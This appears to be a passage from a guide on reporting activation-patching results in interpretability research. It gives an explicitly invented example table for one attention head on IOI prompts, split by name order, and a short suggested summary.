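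A list of 2,160 intervals is too long for the body of a paper. A heatmap of averages beside a heatmap of standard deviations takes up little space and shows which heads vary most. The paper can then describe the groups for the few heads it discusses and put everything else in the downloadable table.

### A model report for one head

The numbers below are invented. The study splits IOI prompts by whether the correct name comes first (ABBA) or second (BABA). All intervals are 95% intervals computed by resampling templates.

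| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Mean fall in logit difference when the head's activation comes from a prompt with three unrelated names; noising, all token positions |
| Prompts | 1,000 pairs from 20 templates, half ABBA and half BABA |
| Average effect | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) |
| Quantiles | 5th percentile −0.97, median 0.50, 95th percentile 1.97 |
| Sign | Corruption lowers the logit difference on 69% of prompts, raises it on 27% and changes it by less than 0.05 on 4% |
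| ABBA, 500 prompts | 0.90 (0.70 to 1.10) |
| BABA, 500 prompts | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) |
| Difference between the groups | 0.80 (0.56 to 1.04) |
| Average for a mix with 80% BABA | 0.26 (0.09 to 0.43) |
| Average denoising effect | 1.40 (1.15 to 1.65) |
| Not tested | Whether the head works differently in the two groups; which components make it less important in clean runs |

Two sentences in the text of a paper would be enough: "Corrupting this head lowers the logit difference by 0.9 when the correct name comes first, but has little average effect when it comes second. The overall average of 0.5 applies to an even mix of the two orders."
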